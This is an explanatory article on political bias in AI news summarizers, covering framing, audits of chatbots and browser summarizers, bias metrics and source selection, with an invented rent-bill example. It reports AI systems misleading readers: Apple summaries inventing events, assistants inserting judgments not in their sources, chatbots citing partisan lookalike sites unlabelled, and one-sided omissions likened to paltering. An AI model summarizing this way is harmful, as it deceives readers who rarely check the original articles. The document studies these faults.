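# Political Bias in Automatic News Summarization

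## What news summarizers do and what political bias means for them

In automatic news summarization, software called a summarizer turns one or more news articles, called source articles, into a shorter text. Many readers now use summarizers built into their web browsers. Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet can each condense the news page on the screen, and *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people using such features in the millions.

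A text has a slant if it tends to favour one political side through what it includes, what it omits or its wording. Whether summarizers add slant to the news, remove it or pass it along is a fairly new question. Zhou and Tan (2023) presented *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization* as the first empirical study of it. Nearly all the evidence since then concerns English-language news, and most concerns US politics.

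### Copied sentences and new prose

An extractive summary consists of sentences copied whole from the source article. *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which the system labels each sentence in the article 1 or 0 and joins the sentences labelled 1. An abstractive summary is new prose, which the model writes word by word, each time picking a word that is probable given the article and the words already written. In training, engineers adjust the model's parameters θ to maximize log p(*s* | *D*; θ), the log probability of a known good summary *s* given the document *D*.

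The survey includes extractive and abstractive summaries of the same news story, in which the acrobat Nik Wallenda announced a walk on top of a 400-foot observation wheel in Orlando. The extractive summary copies three sentences, none of which includes his first name, so it identifies him only as a "36-year-old daredevil" from the Wallenda family. The abstractive summary opens with his name and combines facts from different parts of the story in one sentence. A human-written summary mentions Wallenda's great-grandfather, who died in a fall in Puerto Rico, but both machine summaries omit him.

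A summary made of sentences copied from the article cannot misstate it, but may be repetitive or disjointed. Summaries written in new prose read better but can contain claims that the article does not support.

Work on automatic summarization began in the 1950s, and for decades most systems were extractive. They scored each sentence with statistics, such as how many of its words were frequent in the article but rare elsewhere, and kept the sentences that scored highest. In the 2010s researchers turned to neural networks, which learn from examples and so need many articles with summaries attached, which news sites had. The CNN/DailyMail dataset, for years the standard training material, pairs articles with highlights written by the journalists who wrote them. Models trained on it learned, in effect, what two newsrooms thought belonged in a highlight.

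Large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict and produce text from huge amounts of general text, can summarize news without special training on summarization datasets. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 only a description of the task, and people overwhelmingly preferred its news summaries to those of models trained on such datasets. Most current summarizers run on an LLM. This has made the standard for what counts as important harder to locate, because it now comes from the model's general training and any instructions the product's designers wrote, rather than from a dataset that anyone could read.

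### Every summary is a judgment of importance

A summarizer is supposed to keep the most important information, which assumes that people would agree on what that is. *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019) tested this assumption by having people summarize 100 news articles and highlight the sentences they relied on. The articles averaged between 16 and 17 sentences. All five people agreed on an average of 0.028 sentences per article, or about three sentences across all 100 articles. A majority of three agreed on an average of 0.627 sentences per article. When the researchers gave people three questions that the summary had to answer, the majority figure rose to 1.392. People agree more when they know what the summary is for, but a reader who clicks "summarize" usually doesn't tell the software this.

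LLMs, by contrast, are very consistent in what they keep. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tracked which information survived as 13 models summarized the same documents in 200 words, then 100, and so on down to 10. Each model's ranking of what mattered hardly changed from run to run (an average correlation of 0.98), but it correlated only weakly with the ratings of human experts (0.24, compared with 0.22 for a baseline that picked sentences at random). The documents were clinical abstracts, sections of scientific papers and meeting transcripts, and the experts often disagreed among themselves, so it is a guess that news summaries would show the same pattern. If they do, a great many readers are getting the same judgment of what is important, and few of them would have made it themselves.

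Communication scholars call this kind of choice framing. Most of this literature cites Robert Entman's definition in *Framing* (1993), under which a text frames an event when it selects certain aspects of it and makes them "more salient" than the rest, in a way that encourages a particular reading. Salient here means noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can do up to four things: define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgment and suggest a remedy. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in US foreign news, which singled out certain civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned their aggression as atheistic and recommended American support for the other side.

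What a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes, and a frame can change people's choices without changing the facts. Entman recounts an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people chose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. The programme with the certain outcome was chosen by 72 percent of people when it was described as saving 200 lives, and by 22 percent when the description was that 400 people would die.

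Summarization resembles framing, as Zhou and Tan point out. A newsroom selects aspects of an event, and a summarizer then selects aspects of the newsroom's article. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) gives two real summaries of one story. The human-written one reports that, according to a study, donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold in South Africa as burgers and sausages. The machine-written one describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products. Both can be compatible with the facts, but only the machine-written one includes an evaluation. Human summaries can carry frames too. Pastorino and Moosavi estimate that about 53 percent of the human-written one-sentence summaries of political stories in their BBC material did. It would therefore be odd to ask a summarizer to avoid selection altogether, and more useful to ask whether its selections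 favour a side.

### One bill, two faithful summaries

The following article is invented.

> The state House voted 52 to 47 on Tuesday to cap yearly rent increases at 5 percent. The bill now goes to the Senate. Every Democrat present voted for it, and every Republican voted against it. Median rent in the state has risen 31 percent in four years, and landlords filed 18,000 eviction cases last year, the most since 2009. Representative Dana Ruiz, a Democrat who wrote the bill, said the cap would let "nurses and bus drivers stay in the cities they serve." The legislature's budget office estimates that the cap would save the average renting household $640 a year. The same office expects builders to start about 4,000 fewer apartments over five years if the bill becomes law. Representative Paul Hendry, the Republican leader, called the bill "a promise of cheap homes that nobody will build." Two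 owners of small buildings told a committee that a 5 percent limit would not cover last year's rise in their insurance premiums. The bill exempts buildings less than 15 years old and expires after six years unless lawmakers renew it. A poll in March found 54 percent of residents in favour of a cap and 38 percent opposed. Governor Ellen Marsh has not said whether she would sign it.

Here is one summary of it:

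> The state House voted 52 to 47 to cap yearly rent increases at 5 percent. Median rent has risen 31 percent in four years. The legislature's budget office estimates that the cap would save the average renting household $640 a year, and a March poll found 54 percent of residents in favour.

And here is another:

> The state House voted 52 to 47, without a single Republican vote, to cap yearly rent increases at 5 percent. The legislature's budget office expects builders to start about 4,000 fewer apartments over five years if the bill becomes law. Two owners of small buildings told a committee that the limit would not cover last year's rise in their insurance premiums.

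Faithfulness is how fully the source article supports the statements in a summary. Xia and colleagues measure it by splitting a summary into sentences and having a language model label each one as supported by the article, contradicted by it or unverifiable. Both summaries of the rent bill would score 100 percent, but the one with the $640 saving presents rent as the problem and the cap as the remedy, while the one with the 4,000 missing apartments presents the bill as the problem. Both figures come from the same budget office. Neither summary mentions the exemption for newer buildings, which bears directly on whether builders would stop building.

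This kind of check starts from the summary and compares it with the article, so it cannot detect what the summary leaves out. As *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) notes, an omission leaves no passage in the summary to inspect. People have long exploited this gap. *JANUS* (2026), which tests how LLMs distort the picture while sticking to facts, draws on research into paltering, the strategic use of true statements to create a misleading impression. A summarizer can produce the same text without any strategy, just by ranking the $640 above the apartments.

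Slant and factual error are therefore separate faults, and they occur in every combination in real summaries. Among the browser summaries that Xia and colleagues read closely, one refers to "Russian-speaking minorities" where the article has "Russian minorities", an error that favors no American party. Another says Donald Trump made no attempt to reconcile with his primary rival Nikki Haley, where the article says he made few, and this error does slant the story against him. A third article began with firefighters having a fire under control and then told how it started. The summaries put the start of the fire first, which kept every fact but made the text more frightening. The reordering changed the emotion of this story rather than its politics, but it can slant a political story in the same way.

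Correcting a misleading text does not necessarily correct its framing. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) studies news previews that mislead readers by leaving things out. Corrected previews came closer to the full story's framing but still did not match it.

### Four meanings of political bias

When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a test of political even-handedness in November 2025, it conceded that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025). For summarizers, the disagreement is largely about what to compare the summary with, and there are four common answers.

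One can compare how a system summarizes news about two politicians or parties in similar circumstances. Suppose Republicans had sponsored the rent cap and Democrats had opposed it, with every figure in the article the same. A summarizer that keeps the $640 for a Democratic bill and drops it for a Republican one treats the parties unequally, whichever summary a reader prefers. Zhou and Tan tested for this by swapping politicians' names. Anthropic applies the same idea to chatbots with paired prompts, which make matching requests from opposing political positions.

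Another method is to compare the summary with its source article and look for a change of stance, meaning the favourable, neutral or unfavourable attitude that a text expresses toward a party, politician or policy. By this standard, a summary that keeps the stance of a partisan column is unbiased. Xia and colleagues had a language model label each article and each summary as negative, neutral or positive toward Democrats, and again toward Republicans. They told the model to count a reference to popularity as approval, so the poll figure alone might move the first rent summary from neutral to positive.

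A summarizer that gathers its own material can also be biased in its choice of sources. A reader who asks what happened with the rent bill may get a faithful summary of five articles, all from outlets that oppose rent control. Tests of a model's prose don't detect this bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* excludes web search on the grounds that separate systems handle retrieval and source selection. This kind of bias doesn't arise when a browser feature summarizes the open page, because the reader has already chosen the source.

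The remaining comparison is with a political centre. Xia and colleagues also placed every text on a five-point scale from far left to far right. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), LLMs wrote "neutral" summaries of centrist outlets' reports on 1,018 political events, and the researchers measured whether the wording was closer to left-leaning or right-leaning coverage of the same event. The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to decide where the centre lies, and a centre that suits US politics will not suit Poland's. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and Luo (2026) avoid defining a centre by asking whether people on both sides approve of a text. Balanced approval is one of several rival ideals of fairness.

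A summary can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. Xia and colleagues compare two summaries of the same opinionated article. In Comet's summary, the article "argues that blaming Trump" for a certain problem "is misleading". In Edge's, it "discusses whether Trump is responsible", and only then does the argument that his critics oversimplify appear. Edge's summary is closer to the political centre but less faithful to the article, while Comet's keeps the author's stance and therefore its lean. Comet's is better for readers who want to know what the columnist thinks, but worse for those who want to avoid partisan prose.

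Balanced sources can still produce an unbalanced summary. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) fed models equal shares of left, centre and right articles, in random order, and measured the leaning of the summaries. An even split would have given each side about 0.33. The Llama-3 models gave the right between 0.495 and 0.564, and centrist views tended to be underrepresented across the model families.

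The choice of comparison can reverse which summarizer appears more biased. Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, showed this for gender, using simple summarizers they had designed to behave in known ways. One copied the first three sentences of each article, which cannot amplify bias. Another was deliberately sexist, favouring male words in sports stories and female words in family stories. In the CNN/DailyMail articles, 62 percent of gendered words were male. Measured against a target of equal mentions, where 0 means unbiased, the first summarizer scored 0.12 and the sexist one 0.02. Measured against the articles' own proportions, they scored 0.00 and 0.10. Steen and Markert prefer the second comparison, because a summarizer that must mention men and women equally has to depart from its source, which makes it somewhat less faithful. But even by that comparison, a third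 summarizer that ignored gender and merely took more sentences from sports stories scored 0.14, worse than the sexist one.

Averaging can hide political bias too. If a summarizer gave half its readers the $640 version of the rent story and the other half the 4,000-apartments version, it would show no lean overall, but every reader would get a slanted summary.

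## How widely summarizers are used and how rarely their slant is checked

*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the yearly Digital News Report from Oxford's Reuters Institute, reports that 10 percent of people get news from an AI chatbot in a given week, up from 7 percent a year earlier. Only 1 percent call chatbots their main source of news. Among people who use them for news, 34 percent ask for summaries, which is the most common use in Britain and Canada. When asked why they use chatbots for news, 42 percent say they want more depth or explanation, 39 percent say AI is faster than other ways of getting news, and 36 percent say they want it to summarize complicated stories.

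Other surveys give higher figures, probably because they count looser kinds of use. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) takes the figure in its title from a survey by Ofcom, the British media regulator. In the United States, nearly half of adults occasionally use AI for news, according to a March 2026 survey cited in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). By the Reuters Institute's narrower measure, perhaps 3 or 4% of people ask a chatbot to summarize news in a given week.

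### Summaries that readers did not ask for

Many more people come across summaries while doing something else. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports a survey of nine countries in which 57 percent of people had seen or used AI-generated answers in a search engine in the past week, and 20 percent had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news. The search figure covers every subject, so it overstates how many people read political news this way. Asked why they use AI, 64 percent picked faster and easier answers, and only 21 percent picked more reliable information.

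Google puts its summaries, called AI Overviews, at the top of many pages of search results but withholds them for some news. The Reuters Institute found that in Britain in 2026, searches for the latest events in the Iran war led to links to original reporting, while searches for background could bring up an AI Overview. Background summaries can frame the war in many ways, because explaining why a war began requires naming a cause.

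Browser summarizers run only when the reader asks. iPhones can merge a stack of news alerts into a line or two, although since late 2025 owners have had to turn this on for news apps. Yahoo added bulleted "key takeaways" to its news app in 2024, and other publishers put AI bullet points on their articles. Readers can compare those bullet points with the full text directly below, whereas someone glancing at a locked phone sees only the summary.

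### How often readers open the source

Across 27 markets, 4 percent of people say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19 percent for search engines and 17 percent for social media. These are shares of everyone surveyed, and only 9 percent of people in those markets use chatbots for news, so the 4 percent is somewhere near half of chatbot news users. The Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember or exaggerate how often they click. The share is lower on a different question, where one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

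Browsing records suggest much less clicking. For the Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 900 American adults let researchers track their browsing during March 2025. They made 68,879 Google searches, of which 18 percent produced an AI summary, typically 67 words long. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary and in 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 16 percent of visits to pages without one.

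This study was observational, and Google showed summaries more often for long searches and for questions. A person with a simple question may have no reason to click on anything. Only 5 percent of the links in the summaries went to news sites. Even so, few of these readers opened anything, and a reader who never opens the article can't notice what the summary left out.

### What the audits of news answers measured

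In February 2025, the BBC published the first large test of AI answers about the news. Its journalists found significant issues in 51 percent of the answers they reviewed from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Peter Archer, who runs the BBC's generative AI programme, told Borchardt (2025) that the problems included factual errors, missing context and opinion presented as fact.

The BBC then worked with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, on a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions to the free versions of the same four assistants in May and June 2025. With each question, they asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45 percent.

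Most of these issues had little to do with slant. Sourcing was the most common problem, with 31 percent of answers having a significant issue, such as a link that didn't support the claim. Accuracy was second, at 20 percent. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72 percent of its answers, which raised the overall sourcing figure.

Two of the criteria come closer to political bias. The journalists marked an answer down for context if it left out facts or viewpoints that a non-expert would need, and 14 percent of answers had a significant issue of this kind. Czech Radio's evaluator, for example, found that Copilot had used an article about a debate between two opposing views but reported only one of them. Copilot gave the shortest answers of the four assistants and had the highest rate of context issues (23 percent, compared with about 10 percent for each of the others). The Swedish broadcaster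 SVT thought Copilot's brevity was probably the reason. If so, summarizers may have the same problem, since they are meant to be brief.

The other criterion was editorializing, or adding a judgment that the cited source did not contain. Journalists found significant issues in 6 percent of the answers that referred to their broadcaster's content. Perplexity wrote that Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs with a "politically motivated formula", citing two articles from the German broadcaster ZDF, neither of which described the formula that way. The published percentages measure how often an assistant took a view, but not how often that view favoured the left or the right.

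The graders worked for the organizations whose reporting was at stake, and those organizations were also campaigning for more control over how AI companies use their content. Their judgments of borderline cases therefore call for some caution, though a link to the wrong article is a fault regardless of who grades it. The assistants have also changed considerably since then. Between the BBC's two rounds of testing, the share of answers with significant issues had already fallen from 51 to 37 percent. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* mentions plans to look for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but a second international edition does not seem to have appeared.

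Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) found much better results with newer systems and a different measure in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they wrote multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reporting in six languages. They asked six chatbots all 2,100 questions with web search turned on. The chatbots answered 88 percent correctly, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6 percent correctly. When the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions, accuracy dropped from 87 percent to about 71 percent.

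Over 70 percent of the errors came from searches that found nothing useful or found a different article on the same topic. Chatbots that found the right article almost always read it correctly. This is mildly reassuring about browser summarizers, which don't have to search.

The chatbots did far worse when a question contained a false premise. One question asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article gave a figure of 53 percent but attributed it to the Center for Progressive Reform. A chatbot that answers 53 percent therefore attributes a progressive group's estimate to a conservative think tank. Accuracy on questions with false premises ranged from 19 percent for GPT-5 to 70 percent for Grok 4.

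Suzgun and colleagues also found that the chatbots drew on quite different outlets for the same questions. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its answers, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did, perhaps because the BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site. The researchers did not measure whether any chatbot's choice of outlets leaned left or right. Their main score also could not detect slant in the answers, because each question had one correct option. For example, a chatbot would get full marks for answering that the rent cap would save the average household $640, and its score would not depend on what it said about the 4,000 missing apartments.

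### Apple's withdrawn news summaries

Apple turned off its news summaries in January 2025 after several of them proved false. The previous month, an iPhone had condensed several BBC alerts into a notification that included the words "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself, and the BBC complained to Apple. Another notification, based on New York Times alerts, reported that the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu had been arrested, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant. A third reported that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship before he had played the final.

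Apple brought the feature back for news apps in autumn 2025. Users now had to opt in, and Apple warned them that a summary might change the meaning of a headline.

The BBC could prove its case by putting its own headline next to Apple's. If a phone had instead condensed the alerts about the rent bill to "House votes to cap rents; average renter would save $640 a year", the bill's opponents might have been annoyed, but no editor could have pointed to a false statement. Public complaints are therefore a decent way to find invented facts, but they often miss slant.

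### Why overlap scores cannot register slant

Researchers who build summarizers can't wait for complaints, so they use automatic scores. The most common for the past two decades has been ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004. It measures how much of a human-written reference summary reappears in the machine's summary. In its basic form, for sequences of *n* words,

ROUGE-*n* = (sequences in the reference that also occur in the machine's summary) ÷ (all sequences in the reference).

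Take this 19-word reference for the rent story:

> The House voted to cap rent increases. The cap would save renters money. The cap would slow new construction.

One summarizer produces the first two sentences and another produces the first and the third. Each summary has 13 words, all of which occur in the reference, so both get a ROUGE-1 score of 13/19, or 0.68. Counting pairs of words instead gives both 12/18, or 0.67. The summaries argue opposite sides of the bill, but ROUGE gives them the same score because it doesn't measure which side a sentence helps.

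ROUGE can also miss outright contradictions. If the first summarizer had written that the cap "would not save renters money", the summary would still contain the same 13 reference words and score 0.68. Some versions of ROUGE also penalize extra words, but a single "not" would lower the score very little. A score that compared meanings would probably catch the "not", but it might well still rate the two one-sided summaries about equally.

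ROUGE scores also reflect any slant in the reference. If the reference had mentioned only the $640, a summarizer would score higher for doing the same. This is a practical problem because human summaries of political stories often contain framing, as Pastorino and Moosavi estimated for BBC summaries.

### Tests of chatbots' political answers

AI companies test their models for political bias mostly by asking them questions. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults, including stating political opinions as the model's own and covering only one side. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, the older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Charged liberal questions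 led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 of the company's paired prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded how evenly each model treated the two sides. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 97 percent, followed by Grok 4 at 96, two Claude models at 95 and 94, GPT-5 at 89, and Llama 4 at 66. Anthropic describes seven of the nine kinds of task in the prompts, including persuasive essays, stories and jokes, and none of the seven involves summarizing a text.

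Neither test would suit summaries well. OpenAI counts it as a fault when an answer covers only one side of a disputed question, and Anthropic separately measures how often a model mentions opposing views. But a summarizer that added the missing counterarguments to its summary of a one-sided column would misrepresent what the column said.

The *Washington Post* got less flattering results in June 2026. Schaul, a reporter there, asked AI models to answer more than two dozen questions about disputed policies in no more than 30 words each. He marked by hand whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Grok, which Elon Musk promotes as an alternative to "woke" AI, also leaned left more often than right.

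Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room to add context, and OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. Anthropic's objection has some force for chatbots, but summaries are supposed to be short, and a model with room for only one or two arguments has to leave others out, much as a summarizer does. The length limit can't fully explain the findings either, because Google's Gemini included both sides in more than 90 percent of its answers at the same length.

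One test from outside the companies dealt with news more directly. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about current events. Biased answers from Grok mostly tilted right, and those from the other three tilted left. Of the answers about elections, 90 percent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. That figure combines three faults, so it doesn't show how common bias was. The chatbots were also answering questions rather than summarizing articles, so there was no original text to show what they should have kept.

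Developers have run some tests relevant to summaries. When Apple announced its models in June 2024, it acknowledged that summaries sometimes lost important nuance. It also said its summarizer had not amplified sensitive content in over 99 percent of the adversarial examples it tried, but this was a test for harmful content, not political slant. OpenAI applied its grading to a sample of real ChatGPT use and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of responses showed signs of political bias. The sample presumably included news summaries, but OpenAI gives no separate figure for them. Because most of what people ask ChatGPT has nothing to do with politics, even badly slanted news summaries could have little effect on the overall estimate.

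Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a test that compares political articles with their summaries. Outside researchers, such as Xia and colleagues, have run such tests.

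## Where slant enters a summary

A news summary can pass through four stages. The system chooses which articles to read, selects what to keep from them, puts the selection into words and sometimes adds context from elsewhere. A browser feature that condenses the open page skips the first stage. The other three are hard to observe separately because an LLM usually does them all at once as it writes, so researchers mostly have to compare the source articles with the finished summary.

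### Choosing the sources

Suppose a reader who has heard about the rent bill asks a chatbot what happened. The model turns the question into web searches, receives lists of pages, reads some of them and cites a few in its answer. Slant can enter before the model reads any articles, because a search for "rent cap evictions" will bring up different pages from a search for "rent cap new construction".

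Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, traced these steps during a real campaign. Every day from 17 October to 3 November 2026, they asked five AI models the same open-ended question about each of the 35 US Senate races, collecting more than 15,750 answers. Claude searched for polls in 30 percent of its answers but for the candidates' positions in only 6 percent. GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and focused on the candidates' positions. Searching for polls already favours framing an election as a contest, while searching for positions favours framing it as a choice between policies.

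The models also cited different kinds of pages. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own campaign sites, while more than half of Claude's were to news. The most-used news outlet was the Associated Press for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the *New York Times* for Grok. Two models given the same question on the same day usually shared less than 10 percent of their sources.

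Some of the pages that a search returns come from websites that look like local newspapers but are run by American political groups. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested whether chatbots cite these websites and published its audit in *Politico* in September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2 percent of the 168 answers from seven chatbots cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7 percent of answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the answer's text.

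A reader would have had trouble spotting the problem from the sites' names. The Alaska Independent belongs to American Independent Media, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation is behind The Alaska Navigator.

ChatGPT cited partisan lookalikes in 70.8 percent of its answers and Grok in 29.2 percent. The audit works out to 24 answers per chatbot, so smaller gaps mean little. Copilot's 54.2 percent and Claude's 50 percent, for example, differ by one answer. NewsGuard wrote its prompts with 12 particular sites in mind, six on each side, so chatbots probably cite such sites less often when asked ordinary election questions.

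Left-leaning lookalikes appeared in 36.3 percent of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks were publishing much more at the time, so the difference doesn't establish that the chatbots favoured the left. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in people worrying about chatbots' sources, because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

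NPR, which has no product of this kind, found something similar a month later. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes sites of unknown origin that targeted important House races. ChatGPT's answers drew on these sites, but Google's products avoided promoting them. The supply of partisan material is therefore only part of the explanation, since a search system can limit how much of it reaches users.

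In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots failed less often than pages of search results, and their answers mostly cited state-controlled media at about the same rate. NPR counted a results page as a failure if its relevant links offered only false information.

Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, compared LLMs with Google News more systematically. Every day for a week in May 2025, they asked GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics. Over the week, Google News returned articles from an average of 19.8 outlets per topic. GPT-4o-Mini returned 11.1, Claude 13.1 and Gemini 15.2, although Gemini's difference from Google News was not statistically significant. Telling the models that the reader was rich or poor, young or old, or on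 the left or right did not significantly change the findings. The models are old by now and the queries were all in English, but *Web search in Latin America* (2026) also found that language models used less local and less diverse news than search engines.

Claude gave more prominence than Google News to official and campaigning bodies, including the White House, the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch. For the rent bill, this would be like reading Representative Ruiz's press release instead of a report that also quotes Representative Hendry. GPT-4o-Mini listed 68 outlets that had partnerships with OpenAI more often and higher up than the other systems did. The outlets may have received this prominence as part of the deals, or OpenAI's search may have had better access to their articles.

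The audits seem to disagree about which way the choice of sources leans, but they used different baselines. Minici and colleagues compared models with Google News and found that Claude and GPT-4o-Mini returned more right-leaning outlets than it did, while Gemini returned slightly more left-leaning ones. They also mention an earlier audit that found a left-leaning bias in Google's choice of outlets. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) placed the cited sites on a scale with a fixed midpoint and found an overall tendency to the left. A model could easily be to the right of Google News and still to the left of that midpoint.

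*Media Source Matters More Than Content* comes closer to explaining the lean. LLMs in this study cited left-leaning sources notably more often than traditional retrieval algorithms did, which rank articles by how well their text matches the query. Controlled experiments traced the difference to the outlets rather than the content of their articles. The LLMs could identify an outlet's politics almost perfectly from its name but were poor at judging an article's politics from its text. A model might therefore pick or skip the same report on the rent bill depending on who published it.

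The outlets' reputation for accuracy may account for some of this. *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024) tested how LLMs responded when users said they intended to read or promote particular outlets. The responses generally followed the outlets' trustworthiness more closely than their ideology, except for Llama-3-70B's under one of the ideology ratings. They had at first seemed biased against the right. If a rating system classes more right-wing than left-wing outlets as untrustworthy, a model that avoids untrustworthy outlets will appear to lean left.

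Better sources do not always make an answer more accurate. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of four chatbots, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best average score for source quality (81.5, against 74.3 for ChatGPT), but ChatGPT did best on factual accuracy.

### Selecting the content

Once the system has an article's text, it has to discard most of it. The first three sentences of the rent article give the vote, the bill's next step and the split between the parties. The next three help the bill's supporters by citing the rise in rents and evictions, Ruiz's quotation and the $640 saving. The three after that help its opponents by citing the 4,000 missing apartments, Hendry's quotation and the landlords' insurance premiums. A summarizer that copied the first six sentences would include the case for the cap but none of the case against it.

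Favouring the beginning of an article usually makes sense for news, because reporters try to put the most important facts first. In the news articles that Kryściński and colleagues studied, roughly 60 percent of the most important information was in the first third. But a reporter presenting two opposing arguments must put one of them first, and the choice may be arbitrary.

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, looked for this habit in summaries of 1,000 NPR and CNN interviews, in which an important point can come at any time. They split each transcript into thirds and calculated how similar the summary was in meaning to each third. A summary counted as biased toward the beginning if

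similarity to the first third > similarity to the middle third + 0.05.

Four small or older models produced such summaries in 4.0 to 6.1 percent of cases. Average similarity to the summary differed only slightly between thirds of the article (for GPT-3.5, it was 0.840 for the first third and 0.823 for the middle). But similarity to a whole third is a coarse measure. Dropping the one sentence about the 4,000 apartments would hardly change it, even though the omission would matter a great deal to the bill's opponents.

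When a system summarizes several articles at once, repetition also affects what it includes. LexRank, an extractive algorithm from 2004, ranks a sentence higher if it resembles many other sentences in the input. This works well for facts, since a vote that all five articles mention is probably important, but less well for opinions. If four articles quote supporters of the rent cap and one quotes a builder who opposes it, LexRank will probably leave out the builder's sentence because it resembles few others.

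Research on fairness in summarization began with extractive algorithms of this kind. Shandilya, Ghosh and Ghosh (2018), in *Fairness of Extractive Text Summarization*, ran several of them on collections of texts labelled by a characteristic such as the author's gender or the text's political leaning. The groups' shares of the summaries often differed greatly from their shares of the input. The researchers judged whether a difference was unfair using adverse impact, a standard from American employment law. A group is usually considered to suffer adverse impact if its selection rate is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate.

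Suppose 60 residents post messages supporting the rent cap and 40 post messages opposing it, and a summary quotes 12 supporters and 4 opponents. The selection rates are 12/60, or 0.20, and 4/40, or 0.10. The second rate is half the first, so the summary fails the test. If it quoted 10 supporters and 6 opponents, the rates would be 0.17 and 0.15, and it would pass.

The algorithms had no information about anyone's politics, but slant can arise without it, because a group whose members all use the same phrases can score well for that reason alone. In a 2019 follow-up, Dash, Shandilya and colleagues again found that some groups were under-represented, and they built algorithms that guarantee each group a share of the summary.

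Later work extended the question to abstractive summaries. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) found low fairness in LLMs' summaries and in human-written reference summaries. This research mostly concerns collections of posts and reviews, where each text has one author and often one opinion. It is harder to apply to a news article because somebody first has to decide which side each sentence helps. The eviction figure in the rent article, for example, is a plain fact from a reporter, but it supports the case for the cap.

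### Wording and attribution

A summary can include both sides' main points and still favour one of them, as in this sentence:

> The bill would save renters $640 a year, but Republicans claim it would reduce construction.

Both predictions come from the legislature's budget office. The sentence drops the word "estimates" from the saving, so the saving reads as a fact, but it attributes the prediction of lost construction to a party. The word "claim" also suggests doubt, unlike "said." Treating the two predictions the other way around produces the opposite slant: "The bill would mean 4,000 fewer apartments, but Democrats claim it would save renters money."

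Merging statements from two sources can have a similar effect. A summarizer might write that Ruiz said the cap would let nurses stay in their cities and save the average household $640 a year. Ruiz, the bill's sponsor, never mentioned the $640, but the summary makes this official estimate sound like the sponsor's promise. Browser summaries also contain attribution errors.

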